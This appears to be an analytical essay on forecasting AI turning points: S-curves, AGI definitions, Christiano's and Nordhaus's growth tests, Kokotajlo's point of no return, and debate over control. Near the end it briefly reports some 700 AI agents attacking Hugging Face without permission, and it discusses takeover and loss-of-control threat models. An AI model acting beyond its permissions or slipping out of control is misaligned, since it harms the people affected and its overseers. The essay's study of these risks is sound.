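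A real index can bend for similar reasons: its points have no fixed size, and its benchmarks change as models improve. *General capability*, a forum post, gives the 2024 acceleration as an example.

A bend is more convincing if it also appears on a scale whose units mean something outside the index, such as the cost of a finished job. The data should also come from one edition of the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to a Bayesian method on 4 November 2026, so anyone looking for a recent bend should rescore the old models with the new method instead of joining the two series.

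### Why the middle of an S-curve is hard to see coming

Some forecasters look for the midpoint of an S-curve, where growth is fastest, instead of a bend. An S-curve with ceiling K, steepness k and midpoint m is

y = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Long before the midpoint, the curve is approximately K × e^(−km) × e^(kt). Data from this period can be used to estimate the growth rate k, but not the ceiling K and the midpoint m separately, because those two affect the curve only through the product K × e^(−km). For example, doubling the ceiling and delaying the midpoint by ln 2/k leaves the early part nearly unchanged. In the table k is 0.8 a year, so the delay is about ten months.

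| Year | Ceiling of 100, midpoint in year 0 | Ceiling of 200, midpoint ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −3 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| −2 | 16.8 | 18.3 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 83.2 | 142.5 |

With errors of a point or two, nobody could tell these curves apart three years before the first midpoint. The difference is obvious by year 0, but the first midpoint has arrived by then. Ge and colleagues' single S-curve for time horizons failed this way when new models soon exceeded its implied ceiling.

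Knowing the ceiling would solve the problem, but the share of firms using AI may level off well below 100%. The earlier date of 2029 for half of American firms to be using AI assumes that every firm eventually adopts it. If only half ever do, adoption reaches its midpoint, a quarter of firms, around the end of 2026.

### General human-level AI as the decisive moment

All these tests need a measure, and people disagree about which measure would reveal a turning point for society. The most popular candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's explosion showed that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the effects on the war and on world politics followed quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither a clear signal nor an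 immediate effect from AGI.

The essay's strongest part is its argument about definitions. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI required systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Reaching that point would certainly matter, but no laboratory test can establish it, because the definition describes the world rather than an AI system. For example, an AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job unless society lets it run experiments on patients. Other definitions require AI to understand the world as people do, which nobody knows how to observe. Benchmark scores can be observed on the day a model is released, but a company can train a model to pass a benchmark without making it useful.

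Even with an agreed benchmark, AGI would probably arrive late, because a system that must match people at everything has to match them at the last skill too. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-skill index, AI is forecast to pass the top human tier on abstract puzzles about five years after it does so on scientific knowledge. A government that waited for the last skill before acting would act after most of the change had happened.

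Ajeya Cotra proposes a more concrete milestone in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. She calls AI self-sufficient when it and its robots could keep mines, chip factories and power plants running, and go on expanding, if everyone died. This would be easy to observe, because someone would have to build the factories and robots first. The milestone is a useful outer limit, but it would come far too late as a warning, since AI would no longer depend on people.

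### Christiano's doubling times

Economic growth is easier to measure than intelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on how quickly world output doubles. As AI Impacts quotes it, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, he expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in eight years requires 9% a year, and doubling in four requires 19%.

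Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that slow takeoff is more likely, because someone will first build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI, and that version would already transform the economy. If he is right, people would see economic growth accelerate a few years before the very powerful AI arrived.

The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* questions how much notice that gives. It assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The table shows the results, with time measured from the date when AI output equals human output. The last column adds ordinary growth of 3% a year in human output.

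| Year | AI output as a share of human output in year 0 | Growth if human output is constant | Growth if human output rises 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| −2 | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| −1 | 33% | 20% | 24% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 53% |
| 1 | 300% | 100% | 102% |

The economy first doubles within a year between year 0 and year 1. In the four years before that, it grows 1.98-fold if human output is constant and 2.22-fold if human output rises 3% a year. The first case narrowly counts as fast and the second as slow, but people living through them would hardly notice the difference. In both cases, growth goes from ordinary to unprecedented in about three years.

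If human output stayed constant and AI output grew tenfold a year, the economy's first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. The economy would have grown by just 12.5% over the previous four years.

The test's result can be observed, but only afterwards, and statisticians take time to publish and revise their figures. The test is therefore better for settling arguments about what kind of takeoff happened than for warning a government that one has begun. Worldwide growth of 7 to 11% would be a more useful warning, because in this example it comes two years before AI produces as much as people.

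### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, almost the same pace as Christiano's four-year doubling. He argues that cheaper computing produces this only if firms can readily substitute it for labour and other inputs. If they can't, the scarce inputs hold back growth however cheap computing becomes, because electronic output can't replace goods such as food.

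Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily capital can replace labor. When σ is above 1, capital that improves quickly takes a growing share of income and the economy accelerates. In Nordhaus's simulation, σ is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and technology improves capital by 10% a year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. As *Failed Singularity Model* points out, the rate of innovation never changes in this model, so no breakthrough marks when the acceleration begins.

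Nordhaus derived signs that should appear in advance and looked for them in American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Weakly positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative |
| Information technology a rising share of capital | Weakly positive |
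| Fast productivity growth hidden by mismeasurement | Negative |

Extending the two positive trends put the singularity about a century away. For instance, capital's share of income was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year and would reach 80% around 2100. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches that level. Nordhaus (2021) published the final version under the same title, and a summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, also concludes that the singularity is not near.

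The data in the 2017 version end in 2015 at the latest, long before language models were useful, and the estimate of a century depends on extending slow trends. In a model like his, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to effective capital per worker (capital adjusted for its quality) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, which is 0.2 when σ is 1.25. For capital's share to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio must rise sixfold, from 0.67 to 4, so effective capital per worker must grow 7,776-fold (6⁵). That takes 94 years at 10% growth a year, but 13 years if effective capital per worker doubles every year.

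In the 13-year case, capital's share would rise by a little over 3 percentage points in the first year, about seven times the pace Nordhaus found. That rise should be visible in official statistics within a few years. The model therefore supports his claim that a singularity "will flash warning signals", and the tests are worth repeating with recent data. A rising capital share alone would still be ambiguous, because Nordhaus notes that housing and measurement errors can also cause it.

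He also gives an example of why the last step in automation may not resemble the earlier ones. Cutting a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot makes it infinite. A trend estimated while planes still need pilots contains no information about when planes will stop needing them.

### The point of no return

Growth statistics would not show the decisive change if it came before the growth. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the important date is when people trying to reduce the risks from AI can no longer reduce them significantly. That could be years before AI controls anything. In one of his examples, AI that nobody knows how to make safe is still in a secure laboratory, but rivals are about to build their own and there is no time to persuade them not to. In another, fairly weak AI earns so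 much money that slowing AI development becomes politically impossible.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* develops the objection to growth tests. Faster growth and loss of control would both be effects of better AI, but they may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces, and firms have to build and install the products it designs. A single system that costs a million dollars a day could advise a political faction long before AI was cheap enough for ordinary firms. Governments might also keep their best AI off the market.

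Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonisation. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and most other societies could do little to reverse this. World output was still following its old trend, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Someone watching output would have noticed the shift in power about 150 years late. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and accepts that the point of no return could also coincide with faster growth or come years after it.

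I find Kokotajlo's objection to relying on growth convincing, but his point of no return can't replace the growth tests, because nobody could confirm that it had passed without knowing what people could still have achieved. He also says that influence might fade over several years, and that the fading may already have begun.

It also isn't a single date, because it depends on what someone wants to do. For any one action,

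last useful date = date of the event − time the action takes

If AI becomes able to do research without people in December 2027, a law that takes three years to write, pass and enforce would have to be started by December 2024 to be in force by then. A company that can stop a training run in a day would still have that option until about a day before. A ministry would learn more from listing its options with their lead times than from estimating one point of no return for all of them.

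### Whether any milestone is decisive

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should change nothing for businesses or governments. Even if AI met an agreed definition tomorrow, they expect the economy would take decades to adapt, and people would meanwhile move to tasks that AI hadn't yet taken over. For the same reason, they dismiss the race between the United States and China to build AGI first. Knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly, and they think the advantage goes to the country that puts AI to better use.

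On safety, they distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do, such as spending money or directing experiments. They argue that people can withhold power however capable AI becomes, and that businesses have good reasons to keep AI systems supervised. So they see no level of capability at which control would suddenly become impossible.

They make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without limit. They doubt it will happen, because data collection, computing costs and researchers' habits would slow it down, but they admit they could be wrong. They want early warning systems for it. They also note that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since AGI and recursive self-improvement could each arrive without the other.

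In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan kept the exception, saying that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it, and says that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He thinks the reorganisation of work has barely started, even in software.

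An online reply, *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, objects that Narayanan also describes a future in which chief executives leave most big decisions to AI. A system that could do this would be AGI or close to it. That is a fair complaint about the word "normal", but it doesn't refute him, because he could expect both such systems and decades of adjustment.

A stronger reply is that slow adoption only delays effects that depend on many people using AI. AI research happens inside the companies that build the models, so they can use a new model as soon as it is ready. A government could use one for surveillance or cyberattacks without retraining the national workforce. Control of the most powerful AI could therefore change suddenly even if hospitals and law firms change gradually over decades.

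Capability and power are also harder to separate than the essay suggests. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without permission. People decide how much power to give AI, but they control it only as far as they can enforce those limits, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case seems right for jobs, where thousands of crossovers and slow adoption make a single date unlikely. It is much weaker for AI research, because METR estimates a twofold speedup at Anthropic, caused mostly by AI. That is a step towards the exception Narayanan and Kapoor allow, but it falls short because the speedup could level off.

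The early warning system they ask for would need better data than published benchmark scores. In the earlier illustration, it takes eight months to detect from public records that progress has doubled. If companies hold new models back for three months before release, an inspector who saw the scores as soon as training finished would detect the same change in five months.
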